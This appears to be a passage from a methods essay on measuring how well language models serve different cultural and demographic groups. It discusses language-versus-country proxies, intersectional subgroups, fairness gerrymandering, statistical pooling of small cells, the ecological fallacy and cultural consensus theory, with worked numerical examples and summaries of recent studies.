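The differences would probably be smaller in ordinary conversation, because Zheng and colleagues chose expressions that outsiders find difficult. The Hong Kong questions are also largely in Cantonese, unlike most of the others. Hong Kong's low score therefore mixes the effects of place and language variety, and the benchmark has no Cantonese questions about another place that could separate the two.

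The text that models learn from may be one cause of such differences. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.9 billion web documents and used web addresses to assign about a quarter of them to a country or region. It then compared the mix of cultural topics in places that share a language, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix.

The difference was 0.079 between Egypt and Morocco in Arabic, 0.071 between India and the United States in English, and 0.047 between mainland China and Taiwan in Chinese. Pairs of places that share Spanish or Portuguese differed by 0.035 and 0.028. When the researchers randomly split one place's documents in half, the halves almost always differed by less than 0.002.

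That comparison rules out random variation between documents, but not the influence of a few large websites, because both halves contain pages from the same sites. In about a third of the places, a single site supplied more than half of the documents. The topic labels are also rough. Only 22.4% of those checked matched the choice that two human annotators had agreed on. The study is good evidence that web text in one language varies by region, but weak evidence about which topics differ. It did not test whether these differences affect a model's answers.

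### The case for using language

Language is still a reasonable proxy for a population in some evaluations, and in others it is the variable being studied. If an evaluation tests whether a model works as well in Swahili as in English, the prompt language is the right label.

As Bui and colleagues noted, language is also available even when a prompt has no other clue to the user's culture. A model that receives a question in Japanese about renting a flat has to assume some country, and Japan is a sensible guess. An evaluator reading anonymous conversations has to make the same kind of guess.

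The guess is more accurate when a language's users are concentrated in one country. Nearly everyone who writes in Icelandic has some connection with Iceland, but a prompt in Spanish could come from any of about 20 countries. If 30% of a test's Spanish-language users and none of its other users were Mexican, the proxy formula would shrink a true gap of 0.10 between Mexicans and everyone else to 0.03.

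A model can also do harm by wrongly guessing where a user lives from her language. A woman in London who writes in Hindi may need advice on British mortgages, and a model that assumes she lives in India will serve her badly. A model can reasonably start from the user's language as long as it changes its answer when she says where she is, and an evaluator can test whether it does.

### Separating language, country and dialect

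An evaluator who can vary language, dialect and country should start with questions that people in each country have written about their own country. For Mexico and Spain, each question would appear in Mexican Spanish, European Spanish and English, giving six combinations of country and version. Comparing results across the three versions of one country's questions shows the effects of language and dialect, and comparing the two countries' results within one version shows the effect of country.

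It helps to state the user's country in some questions and leave it out of others. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a design that adds a sentence such as "I am from India" to prompts in English and in the local language, so that the language changes while the stated country stays the same. Questions such as "How do I register a birth?" are especially useful because the right answer depends on the country, which the question does not name.

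The evaluator should also include neutral questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, but write some in each language and translate them into the other. Otherwise a model could score badly in one language only because the questions in that language were translations.

Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions right only in Spanish and 6% only in English. With 500 questions, the difference of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. With a separate set of 500 questions for each language, the margin would be about 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

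When the groups consist of people instead of questions, the evaluator can't assign anyone a language or country, but can compare people who share one and differ in the other. For example, the evaluator can compare French speakers in Belgium with French speakers in France or with Dutch speakers in Belgium. These groups may still differ in income or religion, so the evaluator needs that information too.

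The data often contain only one language for each country. The BLEnD result described earlier supports only the claim that models did worse on Ethiopian culture in Amharic than on American culture. It doesn't show that the models know less about Ethiopia, that they handle Amharic badly, or that they underserve Ethiopians who write in English.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes a suitably limited claim. After testing ten models, the researchers concluded that general language ability alone did not explain the differences in safety, and added that their results could not separate the effects of country and language. Labels in a results table can be just as exact. "Questions about Spain, asked in Spanish" describes what an evaluator measured more accurately than "Spanish speakers", which includes people in Mexico and Peru whom the test did not cover.

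## Handling intersecting and overlapping memberships

A label such as "questions about Spain, asked in Spanish" combines two attributes, and people have many more. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. As Herlihy and colleagues summarise her argument, Black women face distinct patterns of discrimination that cannot be understood by looking at race or gender alone. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The court would not let them combine race and sex discrimination in one claim. It pointed out that the company had hired women, but those women were white.

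Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality is about how several forms of oppression work together. Evaluators use the word more narrowly, for comparing groups defined by two or more attributes at once. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) acknowledge in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* that such a comparison captures only the measurable part of Crenshaw's idea.

Memberships intersect when a person belongs to categories on different attributes, as a Black woman does on race and gender. They overlap when a person belongs to more than one category on the same attribute, such as someone who is both Black and White or who holds two passports. Intersections multiply the number of groups, whereas overlap adds no groups but makes it unclear where to count someone.

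### Counting people with two categories

Suppose an evaluator in Germany has scored 400 people. The 300 who are only German citizens average 0.66, the 60 who are only Turkish citizens average 0.54, and the 40 who are both average 0.60.

| Counting rule | German | Turkish | Dual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every group they belong to | 0.653 | 0.564 | – | 0.089 |
| Half in each group | 0.656 | 0.555 | – | 0.101 |
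| In a separate category | 0.660 | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| Priority to Turkish | 0.660 | 0.564 | – | 0.096 |
| Priority to German | 0.653 | 0.540 | – | 0.113 |

The largest gap is about a third wider than the smallest, although nobody's score has changed. Counting dual nationals in both groups narrows the gap most, because the two groups then share 40 members. It also makes the usual margin of error for the gap slightly too wide, because the formula assumes that no one belongs to both groups.

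With fractional counting, the group sizes still add up to 400, and the weighted average of the group means still equals the population mean of 0.636. Petrova and colleagues did something similar when they modelled which language models people prefer. They averaged the group adjustments equally if a participant had several labels on one attribute, and made no adjustment for that attribute if the label was missing.

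Averaging assumes that people who belong to two groups score halfway between them, which they may not. If the 40 dual nationals averaged 0.50, the model would serve them worse than either group of single nationals. Counting them in both groups would give 0.641 for Germans and 0.524 for Turks, and only a separate category would show their average of 0.50.

The right rule depends on the purpose of the evaluation. In a test of unequal treatment, it makes sense to count people in every group they belong to, because a landlord who dislikes Turks will also dislike those with German passports. A separate category for people in more than one group is better when there are enough of them and some reason to expect their experience to differ. Priority rules, which assign each person to only one group, are the hardest to defend because the evaluator decides which part of someone's identity counts. They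 are mainly useful for matching older data that follow the same rule.

The seven categories in the 2024 US standard allow 127 combinations of answers. An evaluator who treats each combination as a separate group will soon have too few people per group, as happens with intersections.

### A gap that single attributes hide

Suppose a survey has equal numbers of urban women, urban men, rural women and rural men, with these mean alignment scores:

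| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rural | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Women and men have the same average score, and so do urban and rural people. An evaluator who reports each attribute separately will find no disparity, even though half of the population scores 0.20 below the other half.

We can measure how far a cell departs from what its two attributes predict separately. The additive prediction starts from the population mean $A_P$ and adds the deviation of each group the person belongs to, $\alpha_i$ for one attribute and $\beta_j$ for the other. The interaction is whatever remains:

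$$\gamma_{ij} = A_{ij} - (A_P + \alpha_i + \beta_j)$$

For rural women this is 0.50 − (0.60 + 0 + 0) = −0.10. The whole disparity is interaction.

An intersectional group can be badly served without an interaction between attributes. If the scores were instead 0.70 for urban men, 0.60 for urban women and rural men, and 0.50 for rural women, women and rural people would each score 0.05 below the population mean. Rural women would score 0.10 below it, which is the sum of those two gaps. They would be as badly served as before, but the single-attribute scores would now hint at the problem. Exact cancellation, as in the table, would be quite a coincidence. Partial cancellation, where single attributes show a small gap and the cells a large one, is much more plausible.

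### Fairness gerrymandering

A system can treat every listed group equally and still treat some combinations of those groups badly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

A developer who adjusts a model until women match men and rural people match urban people could unintentionally produce the first table, because the adjustment puts no limit on individual cells. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making algorithms fairer often equalise results on single attributes while leaving substantial disparities between intersectional groups.

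The remedy is to check a large family of subgroups, such as every group that a simple rule about the recorded attributes can describe. For alignment scores, an evaluator could look for the group $G$ in that family with the largest value of

$$\frac{|G|}{|P|}\,\left|A_G - A_P\right|$$

where $|G|/|P|$ is the group's share of the population. Each cell in the four-cell table has a value of 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, while women, men, urban people and rural people all have a value of zero.

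Multiplying by the group's share keeps tiny groups with erratic averages from dominating the search, but it can hide very poor performance on a small group. A group that makes up 1% of the population and scores 0.20 below the mean has a value of only 0.002. Boufaied and colleagues used a measure with the same kind of weighting and got values between 0 and 0.03 for every model they tested. These low values are weak evidence of equal treatment because each identity group made up only a small part of the questions.

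Listing every subgroup soon becomes impractical, so Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a prediction problem. Suppose a hospital's system offers extra care to half of its patients. If a rule based on patients' attributes predicts who gets an offer better than a coin toss, the patients it picks out get offers at an unusual rate. Conversely, membership in any sizeable group with an unusual rate can be used to predict offers better than a coin toss. They prove that an efficient method for finding such groups gives an efficient method for finding such rules, and vice versa. The problem is very hard in the worst case, but standard machine-learning methods can often handle it in practice.

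The method has to consider attributes together. A decision tree that chooses one attribute at a time would have no basis for splitting the four-cell population by gender or by place, because neither predicts anything alone.

Kearns and colleagues used an "auditor" to find the subgroup a system treated most unfairly and a "learner" to adjust the system in response, repeating these steps until the two reached an equilibrium. An evaluator who is testing a system without repairing it needs only the auditor. The evaluator should retest any group the auditor finds, using data from people who were not in the search, because a search through thousands of groups will turn up some that look underserved by chance.

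### The cost of more cells

Suppose a survey records 2 genders, 5 age bands, 6 ethnic categories, 4 education levels and 5 religions. These combine into 1,200 cells, so 3,000 respondents would average 2.5 per cell. Even if every combination were equally common, about 100 cells would be empty by chance. Real combinations vary widely in frequency, so many more cells would be empty, and a few would hold most of the respondents.

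If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of a 2.5-person cell has a margin of error of about 0.19, twice the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria in the European study. Getting 100 people into every cell would take at least 120,000 respondents.

Combining only two attributes at a time is much more manageable. The same five attributes form ten pairs with 189 cells in total, and the average cell has between 100 and 375 people, depending on the pair. Petrova and colleagues faced the same limit with over 23,000 participants. Their cells for two attributes typically had 400 to 650 observations, but when they combined age, ethnicity and politics, the median fell to 105 and nearly half of the cells had fewer than 100.

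### Dropping and merging small groups

The simplest way to handle a small group is to leave it out. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 openly available models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, sometimes after telling them to answer as a member of a particular group. They compared the models' ratings with those of real people in that group. Before scoring, they dropped non-binary people, Hispanic or Latino people, people with less than a high-school education, and people aged 70 to 89.

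They dropped the two oldest age bands because each contained a single annotator, and one person's ratings cannot show how a group's opinions vary. They also removed every combination that included a dropped category, and they combined no more than two attributes because narrower groups had too few annotators.

But the study's main finding is that instructing a model to answer as a member of a minority group often made its ratings less like that group's. Because of the exclusions, the results don't show whether this is true of Hispanic people, the largest ethnic minority in the United States. Wightman and colleagues similarly left out respondents who gave their gender as "other" because there were few of them. An evaluator who can't estimate a group's score can at least list the group's name and size in the results, so that readers don't assume the model serves that group well.

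Merging small cells keeps people in the analysis, but the result depends on which cells are merged. If an evaluator merges rural women with rural men in the four-cell example, the new group scores 0.60, which is just the average for all rural people and hides the disparity. It is safer to merge along the attribute that makes the least difference to scores elsewhere in the data, for instance by joining neighbouring age bands while keeping religions separate. Even then, the evaluator cannot confirm that the merged cells were alike, because they were too small to compare.

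### Statistical pooling

Pooling keeps every cell separate but lets small cells borrow information from the rest of the data. A simple version pulls each cell's observed mean $Z_a$ towards the overall mean $\hat\mu$:

$$\hat\mu_a = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \hat\mu)$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true cell scores, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the cell's observed mean, which shrinks as the cell gets larger. Suppose the overall mean is 0.62, $\tau$ is 0.05, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. A cell of six people with an observed mean of 0.50 gets a weight of 0.40 and an estimate of 0.57. A cell of 620 people with the same observed mean gets a weight of 0.99 and an estimate of about 0.50.

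This version pulls the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 towards the average for all patients, though other Hispanic people, other women and other people over 80 would probably be a better guide. Herlihy and colleagues' method, structured regression, uses data from all three groups. They tested it on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, where two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories make 32 cells. In the sample of 5,000 patients described earlier, eight cells had fewer than ten people, including the one with the six Hispanic women over 80.

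1. **Calculate the ordinary result for each cell.** In the hospital data this could be the share of patients whom a model refers for extra care. The uncertainty of small cells is itself hard to estimate, so the researchers estimate one variance from all the cells and divide it by each cell's size.

2. **Describe each cell with a list of features.** Ten features record the single categories, such as "Hispanic" or "female", and another 32 identify the exact cell. The list can also include possible explanations, such as how often a cell's patients were in hospital the year before.

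3. **Fit a regression with a penalty.** It predicts the result of cell $a$ as $\hat\mu_a = b + \sum_j \theta_j x_{a,j}$, where $b$ is a baseline, $x_{a,j}$ is the cell's value for feature $j$ and $\theta_j$ is that feature's effect. It chooses the baseline and the effects that minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{(Z_a - \hat\mu_a)^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The left-hand sum penalises predictions that differ from the observed results, with less weight on small cells. The right-hand sum penalises every effect the regression uses, and this penalty sets many effects to exactly zero.

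4. **Choose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$.** With no penalty, the method returns the ordinary cell results. With a very large one, it gives every cell the same average. Herlihy and colleagues chose a value in between by testing how well each one predicted patients held back from the fitting.

5. **Calculate margins of error.** The estimates are deliberately biased towards the rest of the data, so the usual formula would give margins that are too narrow. The researchers used a resampling method designed for penalised regression.

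For the six Hispanic women over 80, the estimate starts from the overall average and adds the effects of being Hispanic, female and over 80. It moves further towards the six patients' own result only if that improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. With alignment scores, suppose the overall mean is 0.62 and the three effects are −0.03, +0.01 and −0.02. The estimate would be 0.58 even if the six women averaged 0.45, unless the penalized model also kept a nonzero effect for their specific combination of groups.

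Herlihy and colleagues could check their estimates because the full data contained 73,988 hospital admissions. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary cell results, especially for cells of 25 people or fewer. Its margins of error were up to 20% narrower and about as reliable. Two simpler pooling methods, including the one in the formula above, were about as accurate as structured regression, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate margins of error for these methods.

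The drawback of pooling is that it treats a small cell's result as the sum of the effects of each group membership unless the data show otherwise, and six people rarely provide enough data to do that. If a model served Hispanic women over 80 unusually badly, for reasons that didn't affect other women or other Hispanic people, pooling would make them look better served than they are. Crenshaw described this situation. I would not read a pooled estimate as evidence that such a problem is absent, and an evaluator should publish it next to the unpooled result and the number of people in the cell.

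### Testing for an interaction

The same regression can be used to test for interactions. An evaluator fits one model with only the single categories and another that adds their combinations, then checks whether the combinations improve the fit more than chance would. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers.

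In an analysis that treated every recording as independent, there was evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). In an analysis that first averaged each speaker's recordings, race and gender each still mattered, but there was no evidence of an interaction. The second analysis is more trustworthy because forty recordings of one man provide little information about other men. It doesn't rule out an interaction, since 105 speakers may be too few to detect one. Evaluators of language models face the same choice whenever they ask many questions about few people or reuse a few question templates many times.

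### Evidence from identities in prompts

Two 2026 studies of language models suggest that testing combinations of attributes changes the conclusions. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to test items that mention only one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. This produced 479,066 new items for a benchmark called ComFair. In one item, a counsellor advises a man who is leaving computer science and a woman who wants to major in maths, and the model is asked who wants to study a technical subject. A model that had correctly chosen the woman switched to the man when both students were described as "Asian".

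The effects could be large and go in either direction. One task was to recognise whether a text was biased. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding "White" to items about gender lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 0.118, while adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. With "White" added, the model got 44% of its previously correct answers wrong and corrected 15% of its previous mistakes. The ranking of the ten models often changed too.

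Any extra word might affect a model's output, so in another task the researchers also tried "standing" in place of a race. Across five models, "standing" changed the average score by −0.008 and "Black" changed it by +0.102, though three of the models accounted for nearly all of the increase with "Black".

These results show that a conclusion from a single-attribute test can change when a second attribute is added, but they don't show that race and gender interact. Adding the word "Black" would change the scores even if it had the same effect on items about women as on items about men. To test for an interaction, an evaluator would have to compare those two effects.

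Boufaied and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about two people who differed in race and gender, or in race and social class. When the text contained the answer, all six models were more accurate on the race and class questions if the answer fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o, for example, got 79% right when the answer fitted a stereotype and 67% when it contradicted one. On the race and gender questions, five of the six models were more accurate when the answer contradicted a stereotype. GPT-4o got 98% of those questions right, compared with 91% when the answer fitted a stereotype.

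If the reversal is real, it is a good reason not to generalise from one pair of attributes to another. But for race and gender, the reported accuracy on answers that contradict a stereotype equals a separate bias score for all six models, which may be a copying error. The study also has no single-attribute baseline, because the researchers removed the questions in which the two people differed in only one way. Without those questions, nobody can tell whether the combination caused the reversal or whether gender and class behave differently.

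Occhipinti and colleagues compared combinations with single attributes. When instruction-tuned models rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.074, and telling them to answer as a woman lowered their match with women by 0.035. For Black women the drop was 0.087, more than either single drop but less than their sum of 0.109. Part of this gap may arise because the instructions tended to raise ratings whichever group they named, so adding the two drops counts that shared effect twice.

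### Why surveys of people show less

In the European survey, by contrast, allowing for interactions barely improved predictions of people's alignment scores. Petrova and colleagues examined how often people called a comparison between two models a tie, and found that this differed little between cells. Interactions accounted for between 7% and 50% of that small variation. In the United States, no interaction changed a tie rate by more than 2 percentage points. The largest change in the United Kingdom was 8.5 points, but some British cells were small, and in one with 26 observations chance alone could easily shift a tie rate by 12 points.

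The studies measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. The European study compared everyone with a single set of answers from each model, so an interaction could arise only if the opinions of people in intersecting groups differed from what their separate memberships would predict. In ComFair, the model is given the words "Black woman" and can respond to the phrase as a whole, for which it may have learned associations that neither word has alone.

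Averaging also hides interactions. An alignment score combines dozens of questions, so rural women might be unusually far from the model on childcare and unusually close on immigration, and the two differences would cancel out. A single right-or-wrong answer can instead make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose a model answers wrongly whenever the cues in a prompt add up to more than 2, and "Black" and "woman" contribute 1.2 each. Either word alone leaves the answer correct, but together they reach 2.4 and cause an error, so the error affects only Black women even though the cues' effects are additive.

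The European result is also weak evidence about small groups, because it concerns predictions for the whole population. If 250 of 50,000 people scored a full standard deviation below what their separate attributes predicted, including that interaction would explain only about 0.5% more of the variation. An evaluator could reasonably ignore the interaction when predicting scores in general, but not when looking for underserved groups.

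For a test of unequal treatment, it is best to try the combinations directly. The evaluator writes the descriptions of people, so every cell can be filled, and 20 prompts for each of the 1,200 cells is only 24,000 in total. A test of whose opinions a model matches needs real respondents in every cell, so it makes more sense to choose a few combinations in advance, such as gender and religion for questions about family life, and recruit extra people for those.

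## Checking how much people within a group differ

However finely an evaluator divides a population, the members of each group differ from each other, and the group's mean score doesn't show how much. For example, two groups could both have a mean alignment score of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the first and 0.20 in the second. If scores are roughly normally distributed, almost nobody in the first group scores below 0.40, but about 16% of the second group does.

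### The between-group share

The between-group share applies the idea of the between-country share, from the dispute over national culture, to any attribute. For any set of groups that do not overlap, it is

$$\text{between-group share} = \frac{\sum_g w_g (A_g - A_P)^2}{\sum_g w_g (A_g - A_P)^2 + \sum_g w_g \sigma_g^2}$$

where $w_g$ is the proportion of the population in group $g$, $A_g$ is the group's mean score, $A_P$ is the population mean and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of scores within the group. The top line is the between-group variance and the bottom line is the total variance.

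Suppose two equally large groups have mean scores of 0.60 and 0.65, and scores within each have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each mean is 0.025 from the population mean, so the between-group variance is 0.025² = 0.000625. The within-group variance is 0.10² = 0.01. The difference between groups therefore accounts for 0.000625 / 0.010625, or about 6%, of the total variance. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the lower-scoring group outscores a random member of the higher-scoring group about 36% of the time.

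The share can be low even when the gap is large, if one group is small. With the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.10 between two equal groups gives a share of 20%. If the lower group makes up 2% of the population, the same gap gives a share of about 2%.

The share also depends on how many questions the test has. On a single question, individual scores might have a standard deviation of 0.30, which would give the two groups in the example a share of 0.7%. Averaging over many questions raises the share because it removes much of that individual variation without changing the group means.

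When groups are small, chance inflates the share of variation that group membership seems to account for. If an evaluator sorted $N$ people into $k$ groups at random, that share would still be about $(k-1)/(N-1)$, or 37% for 3,000 people in 1,100 intersectional cells.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, corrected for such bias in analysing three collections of offensiveness ratings. No single demographic attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text, and in one collection the highest figure was 1.7%. Two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. These figures concern single ratings, which is probably one reason they are lower than the 15% to 22% that country explained for most models in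 the European study.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a fact about groups as a fact about their members. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already high. Yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. An evaluator makes the same mistake by concluding from a group's low mean score that a model serves a particular member badly.

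*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group labels help to predict how individuals rate the toxicity of online comments. The data covered 22,360 comments, rated by 5,002 people in the United States. The baseline model learned each person's rating habits from their other ratings. The researchers then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the predictions, which were no better than those made with random groups of the same sizes.

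That result doesn't show whether labels help when nothing else is known about a person, because the model already had examples of everyone's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, with 2,614 people and five tasks, such as rating how polite an email is. They trained a language model on the texts and each rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters who also appeared in the training data, these attributes improved the predictions, but an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. For new raters, the attributes hardly helped.

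Most of the gain from attributes came from raters with a unique combination of the four, which worked like an ID number. Raters with common combinations showed no consistent gain. A detailed grouping scheme that seems to predict scores well may therefore only be picking out individuals, so evaluators should test it on people left out of the analysis.

Neither study shows that the differences between group averages aren't real. Wang and colleagues divide a person's rating into a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and a remainder specific to that person. Averaging over $n$ people divides the variance of the remainder by $n$ but leaves the shift unchanged. In the two-group example, the difference between one person from each group has a standard deviation of 0.14, nearly three times the gap of 0.05. With 100 people from each group, the standard deviation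 of the difference between the averages falls to 0.014, and the gap is easy to see.

Their experiments fit this account. When they gave nine language models the raters' profiles and had them reason about the effect, accuracy on individual ratings barely changed, from 0.587 to 0.588, while the squared error in estimating a text's average rating fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that fall may be mechanical, because a model without profiles has the same input for every rater and tends to give the same yes-or-no answer, so its average is close to 0 or 1. Any variation between profiles, even mistaken variation, moves the average towards the middle and reduces the error on texts that raters disagree about.

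A disparity evaluation compares group means, so a label can be good enough for it even if the label is nearly useless for predicting individuals. The risk is that a developer will respond to a low group score by giving every member the group's typical answer.

### Errors that cancel

Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two groups' answers showed that a model can get the overall figure right and still make large errors. This can also happen without a swap. Suppose a country has two equally large subgroups. In one, 90% of people answer yes to a question, and in the other 10% do. A model that answers yes half the time matches the national figure of 50% but is off by 40 percentage points for each subgroup.

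The national figure is a weighted average of the subgroup figures, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If $M$ is how often the model says yes and $H_g$ is how often subgroup $g$ does, then

$$M - H = \sum_g w_g (M - H_g)$$

where $H$ is the national figure. Here the errors add up to 0.5 × (−0.40) + 0.5 × (+0.40) = 0.

Comparing the model's errors on the two subgroups would not reveal the problem either, because the errors are equal. When the subgroups differ in size, the error is larger for the minority. If 75% of the population belongs to the first subgroup, the national figure is 70%. A model that answers yes 70% of the time again matches the national figure exactly, but it misses the majority's figure by 20 points and the minority's by 60.

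Whether this is the model's fault depends on what it knows about the user. The national figure is the right forecast for a user it knows nothing about, but a bad one once she mentions her subgroup, so an evaluator should test the model with and without that information.

Wu and Bodhwani also classified 29 studies by whose answers each study compared with a model's. Some studies made more than one kind of comparison, so there were 38 entries. Only 14 of these used subgroups. The other 24 used countries, regions or whole populations, where errors like these can go unnoticed.

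### Preferences within five countries

Real populations are rarely divided that neatly, but they do vary a great deal. As part of the work behind the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies to each. Three were written to express different values, one at each extreme and one balanced. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might draw on religious faith, while another might be secular. The fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and concern with economic and physical security versus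 concern with self-expression.

Participants' scores on each dimension centred on the balanced replies in all five countries. But every country had a substantial proportion of people in each of the four quadrants, such as traditional people who valued self-expression.

Some of this spread is probably noise. If the requests were divided evenly, each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices. The scores of people who picked at random would then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores were averages over all the requests, so they had less of this noise.

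Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to 21 models, and nearly all the scores for English replies fell in the quadrant for secular and self-expressive values. Noise would not explain why the models all leaned the same way. These replies matched 41% of people's preference scores, where a match meant that a person scored at least as high as the models' lowest score on each dimension. This method is generous because it counts people who are far more secular than any model, and the figure does not mean that people liked 41% of the replies.

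The pattern was the same but weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values and security.

This uniformity also makes differences between people harder to measure. Many evaluations ask participants to choose between model-written replies. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one. A participant who wanted a traditional reply would usually have had none to choose, so her recorded preferences would look much like everyone else's. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

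### Testing whether a group shares a view

An evaluator can test whether a group shares a view before treating its average answer as the group's view. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory for this purpose. It estimates the group's shared answers, and how closely each member's answers match them, without an answer key.

1. **Arrange the answers in a table.** Each row is a person and each column is a question.

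2. **Measure agreement between people.** The evaluator calculates the correlation between every pair of people across all the questions, which gives a second table with a row and a column for each person.

3. **Find the main pattern of agreement.** A standard calculation finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of the second table as possible, known as its first eigenvector. Each person's value in this pattern is a measure of "competence", meaning how closely her answers follow the shared ones.

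4. **Check that one pattern dominates.** If the first pattern accounts for much more of the agreement than the second, the group plausibly shares one set of answers. By a common rule of thumb, it should account for at least three times as much.

5. **Estimate the shared answers.** The estimate for each question is an average weighted by competence. If three people answer 4, 4 and 1 on a five-point scale and have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, it is (3.6 + 3.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 = 3.7, compared with a plain average of 3.

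Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey answers on 12 topics from ten countries. They used Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as ethnically uniform countries, and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as diverse ones. For each country, they asked ten language models to answer as its people would, using six versions of the prompt, and treated the resulting 60 sets of answers as a population. They then compared the shared answers of the human and model populations, and how strongly the members of each population agreed with one another.

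| Topic | Same shared answer, uniform countries | Models' extra agreement | Same shared answer, diverse countries | Models' extra agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | +0.176 | 100% | +0.167 |
| Corruption | 88% | +0.121 | 80% | +0.228 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.150 | 36% | +0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.305 | 44% | −0.031 |

"Extra agreement" is the share of variation that the main pattern explains among the models, minus the share it explains among people. On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the population's, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other, but their answers mostly differed from the population's. On happiness in the uniform countries, the models agreed with each other much less than people did.

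The extra agreement is hard to interpret because five of the ten models came from the Qwen family and two were versions of Llama. Related models given similar prompts will agree more than unrelated people. A fairer comparison would use the variation in one model's answers, or models from ten different developers.

Pothugunta and Lalor also ignored whether a competence score was positive or negative. If a country has two opposed camps, one can score positive and the other negative on the main pattern. Without the signs, both camps look competent, and the supposed consensus falls between their views and may match nobody's. An evaluator should keep the signs, since many negative scores are a good reason to split the group.

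For opinions, "competence" only means agreement with the prevailing view, as Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge. Step 5 gives dissenters less weight, although they may be the people an evaluator of disparities most needs to find. The theory is better suited to factual questions about customs, such as what people in a region of India eat at a festival. For opinions, an evaluator can use the first four steps to check for a shared view and skip the fifth.

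### Matching the group at the individual's expense

If an evaluation rewards a model for matching group averages, the model can score well by treating everyone in a group as average. Zhong, Li and colleagues studied this in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), using 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and seven models. Each model answered 55 questions with no information about the user, and again with a profile of the respondent that included details such as age, education and occupation. They measured alignment as the correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's.

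Profiles raised the average alignment of five models by between 0.03 and 0.27. To see how, Zhong and colleagues calculated a "homogenization rate", the percentage of respondents for whom the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's own answers were. The rate was about 50% when another random member of the group replaced the model, 80.8% for GPT-5.1, and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, which had the highest alignment.

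The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with shuffled group labels. For the five models that gained from profiles, the real rates were higher than expected by chance on all six attributes tested, so the models' answers were moving towards the centre of the respondent's own group, not just towards the middle of the scale.

We would expect a high rate from any sensible guess based on a profile. If a model is given only a person's age and education, the best estimate is the group's typical answer, which has half the average squared error of answering like a random member. A model that always gave the typical answer would have a rate close to 100%. The finding is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the models, but good evidence that a rise in average alignment doesn't show that a model has adapted to individuals.

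When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, the average homogenization rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. They suggest that a history of conversations preserves individuality better than a list of labels, but the alignment scores do not support this well. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's centre without moving closer to the person. Its alignment score was 0.584 with no information about the user and 0.613 with a profile, but only 0.539 after a conversation about careers and 0.574 after one about investments.

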